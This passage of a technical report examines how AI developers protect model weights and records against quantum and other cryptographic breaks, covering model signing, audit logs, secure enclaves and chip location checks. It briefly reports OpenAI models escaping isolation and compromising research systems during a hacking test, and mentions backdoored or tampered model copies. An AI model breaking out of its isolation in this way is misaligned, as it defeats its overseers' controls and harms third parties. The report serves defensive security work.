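The value of intercepted weights probably depends less on their age than on whether anyone can freely download a comparable model. If open models keep catching up within a year or two, few weights from 2026 will be worth decrypting in 2035. In that case, the threat of a quantum computer is a fairly weak reason to hurry to protect weights in particular. A non-quantum attack on elliptic curves is a much stronger reason, because it might work while the weights are still new. If governments stop developers from openly releasing dangerous models, old files could remain valuable for far longer. A developer doesn't need to predict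 which will happen, because a hybrid key exchange protects future transfers against either kind of attack.

### How intruders have got in so far

In the best-known leak of restricted weights, somebody posted a copy of Meta's LLaMA model online soon after Meta shared it with approved researchers in early 2023. The leak didn't involve breaking any encryption.

More recent incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI did not involve broken cryptography either. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that in March 2026 researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files that anyone could open through public web addresses. The following month, Anthropic confirmed that contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model. The company learned of this from an outside tip, according to The Next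 Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The key gave access to the restricted Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but nobody took any weights.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a test of hacking ability, run with reduced safeguards, in which the company's own models got past the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A model running inside a developer's network can therefore pose some of the same risks as a human insider. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company responded by strengthening the isolation of programs and networks and reducing permanent access rights. These protections would also survive a cryptographic break.

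Distillation, which means training another model on many of a model's answers, can copy much of its ability without access to its weights. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) includes a case of illicit distillation involving the company's most powerful class of models. According to the blogger's review, Anthropic expects weight theft to become more attractive as it closes off routes like distillation.

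The public record probably understates how often cryptographic attacks occur. A company may notice a misused API key, but decrypting recorded traffic leaves no trace on its systems, and an intelligence service that succeeded would have strong reason to keep it secret. Even so, these incidents suggest that an attacker seeking weights today would first look for a careless contractor or a badly configured server.

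### The four break cases

| Protection | Large quantum computer | 256-bit curve attack | Lattice break | Weaker symmetric ciphers or hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored file, AES master key | Holds | Holds | Holds | Smaller margin |
| Stored file, key locked with RSA | Fails | Holds | Holds | Smaller margin |
| Transfer using X25519 alone | Fails | Fails | Holds | Smaller margin |
| Transfer using X25519 and ML-KEM | Holds | Holds | Holds | Smaller margin |
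| Login keys on P-256 | Fail | Fail | Hold | Smaller margin |
| Limits on outgoing data | Hold | Hold | Hold | Hold |

A quantum computer or an attack on elliptic curves would break the cryptography that protects logins, as well as transfers that don't already use hybrid key exchange. The encryption on stored files would hold unless it depends on a public key. But an attacker who could forge an authorised employee's login could still get the stored weights without breaking AES, because the key-management system would decrypt them. The main obstacles left would be limits on outgoing data, network separation and monitoring. The developer could shut out the attacker by replacing the login keys, but could not protect transfers that someone had already recorded.

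A lattice break would do little harm to a developer that uses hybrid key exchange if X25519 is still secure. If Curve25519 also turns out to be weak, attackers could read every hybrid transfer they had recorded. A lattice break alone would expose a developer that had switched to using only ML-KEM.

Only a weakening of symmetric ciphers would directly threaten encrypted weights that are stored properly, and AES-256 has a wide security margin. If AES failed completely, the developer could re-encrypt its own copies with another cipher, but a thief who already had an encrypted copy could decrypt it.

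## Signing models and keeping tamper-evident records

Digital signatures let users check that a model file is the one the developer released. This matters for models that anyone can download, because somebody could alter or replace the file on its way to the user. Encryption hides a model's weights, which is unnecessary for these models, and does not show where the file came from. Hash-linked logs address a similar problem with records, such as the transcripts of a safety evaluation, which a company might be tempted to edit afterwards.

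### Signing and checking a model, step by step

The main standard is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one OMS signature covers a whole set of files, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that if publishers signed each file separately, someone could combine validly signed files that were never meant to work together.

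Publishers can sign with their own keys, but the developers of the OMS software recommend Sigstore, a free public service for signing software. With Sigstore, the procedure is as follows:

1. The publisher's software hashes every file. It can split very large files into portions so that several processors share the work.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. It creates a new key pair. The publisher logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that ties the new public key to that account. The certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model.
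4. The software signs the manifest with the private key.
5. It records the signature in Rekor, Sigstore's public log, which returns a signed timestamp and a proof that the log contains the entry.
6. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the certificate, the signature and the log proof. It then hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

In Red Hat's demonstration, deleting one configuration file from a signed model made the signature check fail. The user must specify whose signature to expect, because anyone with a suitable account can produce a valid one.

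Short-lived keys reduce the risk from key theft. The log guards against a rogue insider releasing a model in the company's name, a danger described in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. It makes the insider's signature public, but this helps only if the company checks the log. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the guide to the standard tool, therefore advises publishers to monitor the log for their own identity.

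### The algorithms in use

SHA-256 is the usual hash function for the files. For signatures, Sigstore used ECDSA on P-256 at most steps as of January 2026, according to Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026). The project had deliberately chosen a single combination of algorithms because offering a choice has caused serious failures elsewhere. For example, some programs that check login tokens let the token specify its own algorithm and accepted "none" as a valid value.

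Trail of Bits, a security company, has since helped add a list of approved combinations, including P-384 with SHA-384, Ed25519 and RSA. The verifier's settings determine which are acceptable, so an attacker cannot choose a weak one by editing the file. But this work mainly concerned publishers' keys, so a publisher who switches to P-384 may still depend on P-256 through Sigstore's own services. Signing with a company certificate on P-384 avoids that dependence but gives up the public log.

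Post-quantum signatures are still experimental in Sigstore. The project chose ML-DSA over SLH-DSA because ML-DSA signatures are smaller, and said its public service would wait for a well-tested Go implementation (Sigstore, 2025). It has since decided to keep the older version of its log as the default "for the foreseeable future", because the newer version and the post-quantum change would each break users' software and it doesn't want to disrupt users before it has to. The default way to sign a model uses a 256-bit curve, so it depends on one of the algorithms most in doubt if Valsorda is right about those curves.

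### Few publishers sign and few users check

NVIDIA is the clearest adopter of OMS. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), reports that every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has an OMS signature. NVIDIA also uses the format to sign "agent skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents (NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains how to check the signatures). HiddenLayer, a security company that helped to develop OMS, says that Google's model hub Kaggle is also adopting it.

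Two studies measured signing on Hugging Face, but both are older than OMS. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. It counted an earlier kind of signature, which covers edits to a repository, so it cannot show how many models have OMS signatures now. The earlier signatures were also hard to check independently because Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) had to rely on the website's own "verified" labels instead.

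Operators rarely check signatures automatically when they deploy a model. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that they still have to set up the check by hand. A server usually downloads the weights from a storage address whose contents can change, then starts answering users without verifying anything.

The time it takes to check a model is a poor reason to skip the check. For models of 2 to 140 GB, Kliukovkin found that delivery took under 0.1% longer when the server hashed the file as it downloaded, and up to 53% longer when it did so in a separate pass afterwards. Hashing is a bigger burden for developers who repeatedly modify a model of a terabyte or more and must sign each version, so *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes moving the work to graphics chips. A check at start-up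 also misses any changes that another program with access to the same storage could make to the weights afterwards.

### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows that someone able to use the publisher's key or account signed exactly these files, but not that the model is safe or that its training data was clean. A developer can unknowingly sign a model that learned a backdoor from poisoned data, and someone who removes the safety training from an open model can validly sign the result under their own name. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, customers installed malware that arrived in properly signed updates.

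CoSAI suggests signing other claims as well, such as how a developer trained a model or what it scored on a test. The signature shows who made the claim, so users know whom to stop trusting if it turns out to be false, but they need some other way to check whether the claim is true. Sigstore does not cover training data or a model's answers. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, Sharif proposes linking the two with a chain of signed records. Checking which model a remote server is running requires signatures from the server's hardware.

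NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them. CoSAI recommends signing both when training ends and at publication, because an insider could alter a model in between.

Signing protects against a model hub altering a model only if users check the signature and it covers everything that affects the model's behaviour. CoSAI's claim that signing "completely eliminated" this risk is therefore too strong. Publishers often sign the weights but not the templates that wrap a user's message, which people tend to treat as editable. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this gap. The attack fails if the publisher signs the whole release and the server verifies all of it when the model runs.

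### The copies that people actually run

Many people who run models on their own computers use quantized copies, which store each weight in fewer bits (for instance, about 4 instead of 16). A third party usually makes the copy. The copy's hash differs from the original's, so the developer's signature cannot be used to verify it. The third party can sign the copy, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest third party can also validly sign a backdoored copy.

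An outsider could instead quantize the signed original again and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantized copies on Hugging Face and found that none recorded enough information to do this. The exact bytes of a quantized file depend on the compiler and its arithmetic settings, and the file format has no field for either. When they supplied missing details for four repositories, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight files exactly.

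The problem looks fixable, because one compiler setting produced identical files on every platform tested and made the model's predictions only 0.06% worse on a standard measure. Accepting a close match instead would be risky, because random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as ordinary rounding differences, and the statistical test missed a targeted edit.

### Hash-linked logs and commitments

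Suppose a developer runs a million safety tests, and a regulator wants to be sure nobody will alter the transcripts later. The developer hashes each transcript, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the last two steps until one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. Changing one character in any transcript changes the root.

The developer commits to all million transcripts without revealing them by giving the regulator the root, which is 32 bytes with SHA-256. To prove later that a transcript is the original, the developer supplies it with the 20 neighbouring hashes that lead from it to the root, totalling 640 bytes. If a record is short or predictable, the developer should add a long random value before hashing it. Otherwise someone could guess the text, as happened with the title of Anthropic's lattice paper.

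As an audit log grows, its operator regularly signs the latest root, producing a checkpoint, and proves that each new tree contains the old one unchanged. A dishonest operator could still show different trees to different people. Transparency.dev's *TrustFabric and Post-Quantum* describes the usual defence, in which independent witnesses check that the log has only grown and then sign the checkpoint too. Sigsum, a log design presented in material from the Swedish university KTH, is meant to work even if an attacker holds the signer's key, the log's key and the keys of a few witnesses.

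Tamper evidence depends on someone outside the company keeping a root. A company that holds the only copy can edit a record, recompute every hash and present a consistent log. Outsiders also can't use the log to detect results that were never entered. If a developer runs an evaluation ten times and logs only the best result, the log will contain no trace of the other nine. A regulator can make selective logging harder by requiring the developer to register each run before it starts.

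### What a forger could do

An attacker who could forge signatures could release a backdoored model in any developer's name. The forged signature would pass verification, so users who checked it might trust the file more than an unsigned one.

In Sigstore, the long-lived keys of the certificate authority and the log would be the most valuable targets. A publisher's key is of little use after its certificate expires, as long as the log's timestamps are genuine. But a forger with the log's key could create false timestamps and checkpoints.

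*Quantum Proofing Sigstore* (Conner, 2026) presents a prototype in which the log signs with both ECDSA and ML-DSA while the certificates keep their old signatures. An attacker could still forge a certificate, but would have to record its use in the log, where the real publisher might notice. Conner compares this to monitoring, since it detects a forgery without preventing it. Someone may already have loaded the model before the publisher notices the forgery.

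A forger could also discredit an honest log. Transparency.dev explains that a forged checkpoint listing different entries would make the log appear to have misbehaved, because nobody could tell it from a real one. A company embarrassed by its own audit log could likewise claim that a damaging checkpoint was forged. Extra witnesses protect against the theft of one witness's key, but if they all use the same algorithm, breaking it compromises them all.

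### Timestamping and re-signing

The signer sets the date inside a signature, so once forgery is possible, an attacker can produce a signature dated 2025. A user who has never seen the file before cannot tell the forgery from a genuine signature, so real signatures from 2025 stop being useful evidence. Trail of Bits notes that software signed today may stay in use for 20 years, while its signature may become untrustworthy within 10.

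A publisher can prevent this by re-signing before the break. The manifest already contains the hashes, so the publisher can sign it with ML-DSA or SLH-DSA without reading the weights again, provided that SHA-256 is still secure and the manifest comes from a trusted copy. If the publisher no longer exists, an archive or model hub can timestamp the old signature by signing a statement that it existed on a certain date. The timestamp must use an algorithm that will survive the break, because a timestamp signed with P-256 would fail along with the original P-256 signature.

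Users' software must then require the new signature, or an attacker can remove it and forge the old one. In 2025 Sigstore listed this among its unresolved questions.

Hash-linked records are more durable than signatures alone, because the ability to forge signatures does not help anyone alter a hashed record undetected. If a regulator, a university and a newspaper each save a log's root in December 2026, anyone can check an entry against those copies in 2036, even if every signature from 2026 has become forgeable. A match shows that the model's signature existed by December 2026. Sigstore's developers note that the log's SHA-256 tree needs no post-quantum replacement, although the signatures on its checkpoints do. Since nobody outside a small group knows whether 256-bit curves are already weak, a root saved in 2025 is better evidence than one saved next year.

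### Signature size hardly matters for model files

| Algorithm | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA on P-256 | 65 | 70–72 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 |
| SLH-DSA, depending on version | 32–64 | 7,856–49,856 |

Even the largest SLH-DSA signature is only about one three-millionth the size of a 140 GB model, so a publisher could attach both an ML-DSA and an SLH-DSA signature without noticeably increasing download time. SLH-DSA suits model signing well because the manifest already depends on a hash function, so SLH-DSA adds no new kind of mathematical assumption.

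Entry size matters in a log that stores millions of small entries. In Conner's prototypes, adding ML-DSA to every certificate increased a log entry from 1.7 KB to 19.3 KB. Letting one set of signatures cover a batch of 295 certificates reduced this to about 490 bytes per certificate, but every user would need new software. Blauzvern's *Simplicity through Transparency* outlines a design for Sigstore that would reduce the data needed for verification to a signed checkpoint. Some other logs are further ahead. Transparency.dev reports that its log software already accepts ML-DSA keys and that its test witnesses sign with ML-DSA-44.

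### The four break cases

| Protection | Large quantum computer | 256-bit curve attack | Lattice break | Weaker symmetric ciphers or hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigstore signature on P-256 | Fails | Fails | Holds | Weakens |
| Signature and certificates on P-384 | Fail | Hold | Hold | Weaken |
| ML-DSA signature | Holds | Holds | Fails | Weakens |
| SLH-DSA signature | Holds | Holds | Holds | Weakens |
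| Log checkpoints signed with P-256 or Ed25519 | Fail | Fail | Hold | Weaken |
| Log root that outsiders saved before the break | Holds | Holds | Holds | Weakens |

A quantum computer or an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves would defeat today's usual method of signing models. An attack on lattice cryptography would do little harm now, because hardly any model relies on ML-DSA, but it would do a great deal of harm if developers switched to ML-DSA alone. Adding an SLH-DSA signature would protect against that, if users' software required both signatures.

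Only a weakness in the hash function would affect every row of the table, and it would probably endanger new records first. A dishonest developer who could find collisions could commit to one version of a transcript and later produce another. Honest records from before the break would be safer, so auditors would probably have time to rehash them with another function. But after a break, auditors should stop accepting new SHA-256 commitments from developers they don't trust.

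## Secure enclaves and remote attestation

A secure enclave is a part of a processor that keeps code and data secret even from the machine's owner. It can help protect model weights while a server is using them, when encryption on disk no longer protects them. It can also produce an attestation, a hardware-signed statement about its software. An attestation can help users check which model a remote server is running, which a signed model file doesn't show. On current servers, an enclave usually holds a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the hardware with others.

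### Encrypted memory, measurement and the signed report

Normally the hypervisor, the program that manages a server's virtual machines, can read everything inside them. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that AMD's enclave technology, SEV-SNP, is designed to protect virtual machines from a hostile hypervisor. A small separate processor on the chip generates a random AES key for each virtual machine. Data is readable inside the chip, but the hardware encrypts it before sending it to the memory modules, so a hypervisor that reads the memory gets only ciphertext. Encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from replacing a block of memory with an older copy. The hardware therefore keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each block and where it belongs, and raises an error if an access doesn't match.

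As the virtual machine starts, the small processor measures the machine's software. It hashes each block of memory with SHA-384, then hashes the result together with the block's address and the running hash of all earlier blocks. Loading the same blocks in a different order therefore changes the final hash. The measurement typically covers the firmware, the operating system's core and its start-up options, but not files loaded later from a disk or the network.

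The attestation report is about a kilobyte long. It contains the measurement, the firmware versions, the security settings and 64 bytes that the software inside the enclave can set. The processor signs the report with a key unique to that chip. AMD signs a certificate for the chip's key with an intermediate key, and signs the intermediate key's certificate with its root key. Whoever checks the report should already have a copy of the root certificate, since an attacker could substitute a false one during a download.

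A valid report shows that a genuine chip started a specific piece of software. The verifier still has to know which measurement to expect and whether that software is trustworthy. To connect a measurement to published source code, outsiders must be able to rebuild the program byte for byte. Even a different timestamp inside a file would change the measurement.

### Attesting a model server with an accelerator

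Protecting a model's weights and prompts requires enclaves on both the main processor and the accelerator. The main processor prepares the prompts and handles the weights before they reach the accelerator, whose memory then holds both (Hazy Research, *Mind the Trust Gap*, 2025). NVIDIA's H100 was the first graphics processor with its own enclave.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a reference design for running a model this way. With enclaves on both chips, a typical sequence is:

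1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and stores the encrypted file on the host. The decryption key stays in a key-management system.
2. The host starts the enclave, and the processor measures the program inside it.
3. That program checks a signed report from the accelerator and sets up an encrypted channel to it.
4. The program creates a new key pair and asks the processor for a report that covers the public key.
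5. The key-management system checks the report's certificates, signature, measurement and firmware versions. If they are acceptable, it encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key and sends it over.
6. The program decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the accelerator and sends them through the channel. The accelerator decrypts them in its own memory.
7. A user's device checks a report in the same way, then encrypts the prompt so that only the enclave can read it.

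To stop the host from presenting an old report, the verifier can send a random number that the new report must include.

The AI company Cohere describes a similar commercial service, Model Vault Encrypted, which runs models in a protected virtual machine on Intel or AMD hardware. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* says that Intel's online service, Intel Trust Authority, checks the attestation reports. A customer using an Intel server therefore relies on Intel both to make the chip and to check its report.

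Step 5 is the most exposed to "harvest now, decrypt later". The host already has the encrypted weights, so it needs to record only one short message, the encrypted key. If the enclave's public key uses RSA or an elliptic curve, and the connection carrying the message also uses only classical key exchange, a later break would reveal the key to the weights. The limits on outgoing data that protect against bulk theft would not help. Developers should move this exchange to a hybrid with ML-KEM now, even if the signatures on the reports have to wait for new hardware.

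The key-management system can also fail without a cryptographic break. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if it runs in an ordinary cloud account, an attacker who takes over an administrator's login could change the access policy and decrypt the weights without an enclave. They read RAND's requirements for its two highest security levels as ruling out this arrangement, because the weights' key must be created inside the enclave and never leave it.

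### Three uses in AI safety

Enclaves can protect weights on machines that the developer doesn't own. NVIDIA proposes that AI companies install models in enclaves on customers' servers and keep "exclusive control" of the weights. For very dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that developers might also deny their own staff access from the start of training.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles requests too demanding for a phone, and its main purpose is to keep those requests private. It originally ran only on Apple's own chips. An outside evaluator could use the same kind of protection to hide confidential questions about weapons from a model's developer.

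In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, using Intel processors, NVIDIA accelerators and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple devices will trust only software that Apple has approved, and that the company will publish every program for inspection. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware in the system. Attestation of components that could leak users' data depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple planned to phase in these protections over the summer.

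The two roots protect against a stolen key, but they protect against a mathematical break only if the vendors use different algorithms. Apple plans to update its security guide later in 2026, according to InfoQ (2026), and could name the algorithms there.

The guarantees also depend on who controls the chain. Apple made the chips and wrote the software for the original system, and Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) says it "effectively owns the attestation keys", so attestation gave users only limited guarantees. The signatures alone would not stop Apple from misusing the system, but inspection by researchers would make secret misuse difficult. The partnership with Google brings in outside hardware vendors, and InfoQ reports that the certificate company DigiCert now offers independent attestation on Google Cloud.

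Remote attestation does not automatically prove which model or filter a server is running. In the reference design, the measured program is a general-purpose loader that can run many different models, so its measurement would be the same for a model with safety training and a copy without it. To identify the model, the loader has to hash the weights and include the hash in the part of the report that software can fill in. The verifier must then trust the loader's code to report the correct hash, so its source needs to be open to inspection. A safety filter needs similar treatment, especially if its settings are loaded after start-up. The operator must also send every request through the attested server, but a report from one machine can't show whether this happens.

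### P-256 or P-384

Intel and AMD both sign attestation reports with ECDSA, but on different curves. Intel's current technology, TDX, uses P-256. The key that certifies the signing key is also on P-256, according to documentation from the security company enclaive. AMD uses P-384.

| Hardware | Algorithm and curve | If only 256-bit curves are weak |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | ECDSA on P-256, for the report and the chip's certification key | An attacker can forge reports |
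| AMD SEV-SNP | ECDSA on P-384 for the report | The report's signature holds |
| NVIDIA accelerators | Check the certificates that the device supplies | Depends on the curve and on the main processor's report |
| Arm-based processors | Check the chip maker's certificates | Depends on the curve |

Certificates name their own signature algorithms, so an assessor with access to a device can read them directly. Arm designs technology that other companies build into chips, so each product is worth checking. AMD publishes its root and intermediate certificates for each processor generation. These also need checking, because signing the attestation report with P-384 would not help if a certificate above it used a weaker curve.

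A strong signature from the accelerator can't make up for a weak one from the main processor. In the TEE.fail attack, discussed below, researchers who could forge Intel reports presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. Their workload passed NVIDIA's check even though it ran without enclave protection. An attacker who could break P-256 could probably do the same without physical access to a server. If Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves, a developer that relies on TDX to protect its weights has a more urgent problem than one that uses AMD's equivalent.

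### Physical attacks defeated enclaves without breaking the mathematics

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that used cheap equipment on servers they had physical access to. The targets included SGX, Intel's older enclave technology, which protects a single program instead of a virtual machine.

| Attack | Research teams | What it defeated | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and Birmingham | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 |
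| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Intel SGX | Up to $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and Synkhronix | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and, through Intel's reports, NVIDIA's protection | Under $1,000 |

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the equipment for the first two attacks at $50 to $1,000. KU Leuven puts the equipment for Battering RAM at less than 50 euros and says that fixes for a 2024 attack had left the underlying hardware exposed.

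TEE.fail had the broadest effect. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *Poster* that they extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's system rated fully up to date. With that one key they could sign false reports for any Intel processor. They also recovered signing keys from inside an AMD enclave that had AMD's newest protection against such attacks. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000, which suggested that only well-funded laboratories could carry out these attacks.

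None of the three attacks required breaking AES or solving the elliptic-curve problem. Chuang and colleagues blame the way server chips apply AES to memory. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers had stronger protection, which the company gave up to increase encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

Intel and AMD replied that they do not promise their enclaves will resist attackers with physical access (SecurityWeek), and neither plans a fix for TEE.fail (SC Media). Intel told the researchers that a microcode update, which changes a processor's internal instructions, cannot repair the memory encryption in existing chips. AMD has sometimes addressed physical attacks anyway. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces updates, available since December 2025, against a different physical attack that could let an intruder run code on AMD's security processor.

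The vendors' position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company. The bank mainly fears hackers and dishonest administrators, and the cloud company guards its buildings and has a reputation to protect. The position is much less reassuring when a model runs on a customer's own premises. NVIDIA's proposal for such servers depends on the enclave to keep the weights from the customer, but NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists physical attack among the threats its technology does not protect against. The same problem arises when a developer uses its own machines to prove something to a regulator. At its two highest security levels, RAND requires enclaves to protect against physical attacks, and Intel's and AMD's enclaves don't meet that requirement unless they are in a secure building.

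A normal attestation report doesn't reveal where a machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes matching it with a second signed statement from the cloud provider, so that a verifier can reject a genuine chip on an attacker's premises. A stricter option is to accept only listed chips in known buildings. Several blockchain projects are adopting these measures, and Apple's hardware ledger could serve a similar purpose. A location check adds another signature, whose algorithm the assessor also has to identify.

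### Attacks that needed only software

Enclaves are supposed to stop a hostile host with no special equipment. But Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the secret seed from an AMD processor of the Milan generation, the first with SEV-SNP. Anyone with the seed can forge reports for any firmware version, including versions with all the latest fixes. Shen and Qin told AMD about the first part of the attack in January 2026 and the second in April, and AMD issued a security notice in May. AMD had acknowledged the flaw behind the first part in 2021, without saying how serious it could be.

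A firmware update can't replace a seed that someone has already copied, and an attacker could forge a report that lists the update as installed. The safest response is for verifiers to stop accepting certificates for that generation of processors. No one has shown that the attack works on AMD's later processors.

One recent failure did involve cryptography. Google researchers discovered that attackers could load malicious microcode onto AMD processors and remove an enclave's protection. The blog Unmitigated Risk attributes this to an insecure hash function that AMD used to check microcode signatures. AMD fixed the flaw with microcode and firmware updates, and attestation can show whether an enclave's host has them. An assessor who had looked only at the algorithms in the attestation report would have missed the flaw, because the weak hash was in the chip's update process.

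### What a manufacturer can change after selling a chip

On AMD's Milan processors, the secret seed and the boot ROM, the first program to run, are permanent. The boot ROM checks the next program before starting it. AMD can update that next program, the rest of the security firmware and the microcode.

The key that signs reports falls between these two categories. The chip derives it from the permanent seed and the firmware versions through repeated hashing. A firmware update therefore produces a new key, and someone who learns only the old key can't calculate the new one. Intel's certification key also changes with the firmware version. Verifiers keep their copies of the manufacturer's root certificate in ordinary software, which their owners can update.

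These changes replace a key but not the algorithm. A manufacturer could in principle release firmware that derives an ML-DSA key from the old seed, and issue certificates for it. But if the boot ROM still accepts firmware signed with RSA or elliptic curves, someone who can forge those signatures could load false firmware and take the new key, so full protection from a quantum computer requires a new chip.

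Both companies have begun with the signatures on firmware. AMD's list of features for its EPYC 9006 processors includes post-quantum support described as "LMS only". LMS is a hash-based signature scheme whose one-time keys must never be reused. That suits a manufacturer signing occasional firmware updates much better than a chip signing reports on demand, so this support probably doesn't extend to attestation reports. The processors are only just arriving, and the full range won't ship until 2027, according to TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip*.

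Intel's Xeon 6 server processors already check microcode with a quantum-resistant method. *Securing the Future* commits Intel to full post-quantum compliance on all new platforms by 2030, but gives no separate date for TDX reports. A server bought in 2029 could therefore still sign its reports with P-256 well into the 2030s. Buyers of AI servers should ask separately about the report, the certificates above it and the boot ROM, since "post-quantum support" may refer to only one of them.

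Moving the reports to post-quantum signatures involves trade-offs. An ML-DSA-65 signature is about three times the size of AMD's entire report, which makes it awkward to fit into fixed formats. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) notes that SLH-DSA is slow to sign and that ML-DSA can leak its key through side channels such as timing. Such leaks matter more for enclaves than for most systems because an enclave runs on the host it must keep secrets from, and that host can closely observe its operation.

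### The four break cases

| Protection | Large quantum computer | 256-bit curve attack | Lattice break | Weaker symmetric ciphers or hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted memory | Holds | Holds | Holds | Smaller margin |
| Intel TDX report on P-256 | Fails | Fails | Holds | Weakens |
| AMD report on P-384 | Fails | Holds | Holds | Weakens |
| Weights' key sent using X25519 alone | Fails | Fails | Holds | Smaller margin |
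| Weights' key sent using X25519 and ML-KEM | Holds | Holds | Holds | Smaller margin |
| Firmware check using LMS | Holds | Holds | Holds | Weakens |

The table assumes that nobody tampers with the server physically and that AMD's upper certificates don't use a 256-bit curve.

A quantum computer would let an attacker impersonate an enclave, though not decrypt its memory. Impersonation can be just as damaging, because a key-management system that accepts a forged report will release the key to the weights. TEE.fail showed that a single Intel key is enough to forge reports for any Intel processor, so even a quantum computer that took 264 days to break each key could carry out this attack, provided that verifiers still accepted the broken key's firmware version at the end.

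An attack on 256-bit curves would have the same effect on Intel's reports, possibly much sooner. Moving to AMD hardware would help if P-384 remained secure, but a large developer could not replace its servers quickly. A lattice break would not affect today's reports, which don't depend on lattices. A weakness in the hash function would endanger the measurement as it would a model's fingerprint, though SHA-384 has a larger security margin than SHA-256.

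Until new chips arrive, a developer can limit what an attacker can do with a forged report. Besides checking reports, the key-management system can accept requests only from listed machines over a private network. For the riskiest models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key-management system offline except when an enclave needs to load the weights, so that a forged report sent at any other time gets no response.

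## Verifying chips and computing work

Export controls on AI chips, and any future treaty that limits AI, depend on knowing where the chips are and what they are computing. Attestation can show what software a chip has started, but not which country it is in or what its owner's other chips are doing. Researchers have proposed ways to fill these gaps, but most are still designs or prototypes.

Smuggling is the immediate concern. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is a chance to divert it.

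Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who with two colleagues at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared ways to locate a chip. These included inspections (in person, by post or by video), inventory software, satellite positioning and timed replies over the internet. Only in-person inspections and timed replies were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

### How a timed reply limits the distance

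To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signature, and the server measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply takes time *t* and *c* is the speed of light, the distance *d* to the chip must satisfy

*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

Suppose a company in Malaysia buys chips for a data centre in Johor, and a trusted server in Singapore receives a signed reply from one of them 5 milliseconds after sending a request. Light travels 1,500 km in that time, so the chip is at most 750 km away, since the signal has to go there and back. A reply from Hainan, in the far south of China and almost 2,000 km from Singapore, would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip is not there or anywhere on the Chinese mainland.

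Light travels about a third slower in ordinary optical fibre than in a vacuum, which would reduce the limit from 750 km to 500 km. A cautious regulator would still use 750 km, because signals travel faster by radio than through fibre.

A slow reply shows very little about a chip's location, because a chip that takes 40 milliseconds to respond could be 6,000 km away or next door on a congested network. Since congestion only adds time, the regulator can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, but the method works only with trusted servers fairly close to the chips. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the US think tank IAPS, concludes that timing is much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake, and precise enough to enforce export controls. It also judges that the check could be added to chips fairly cheaply with software alone.

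### The check also needs a key that nobody can copy or forge

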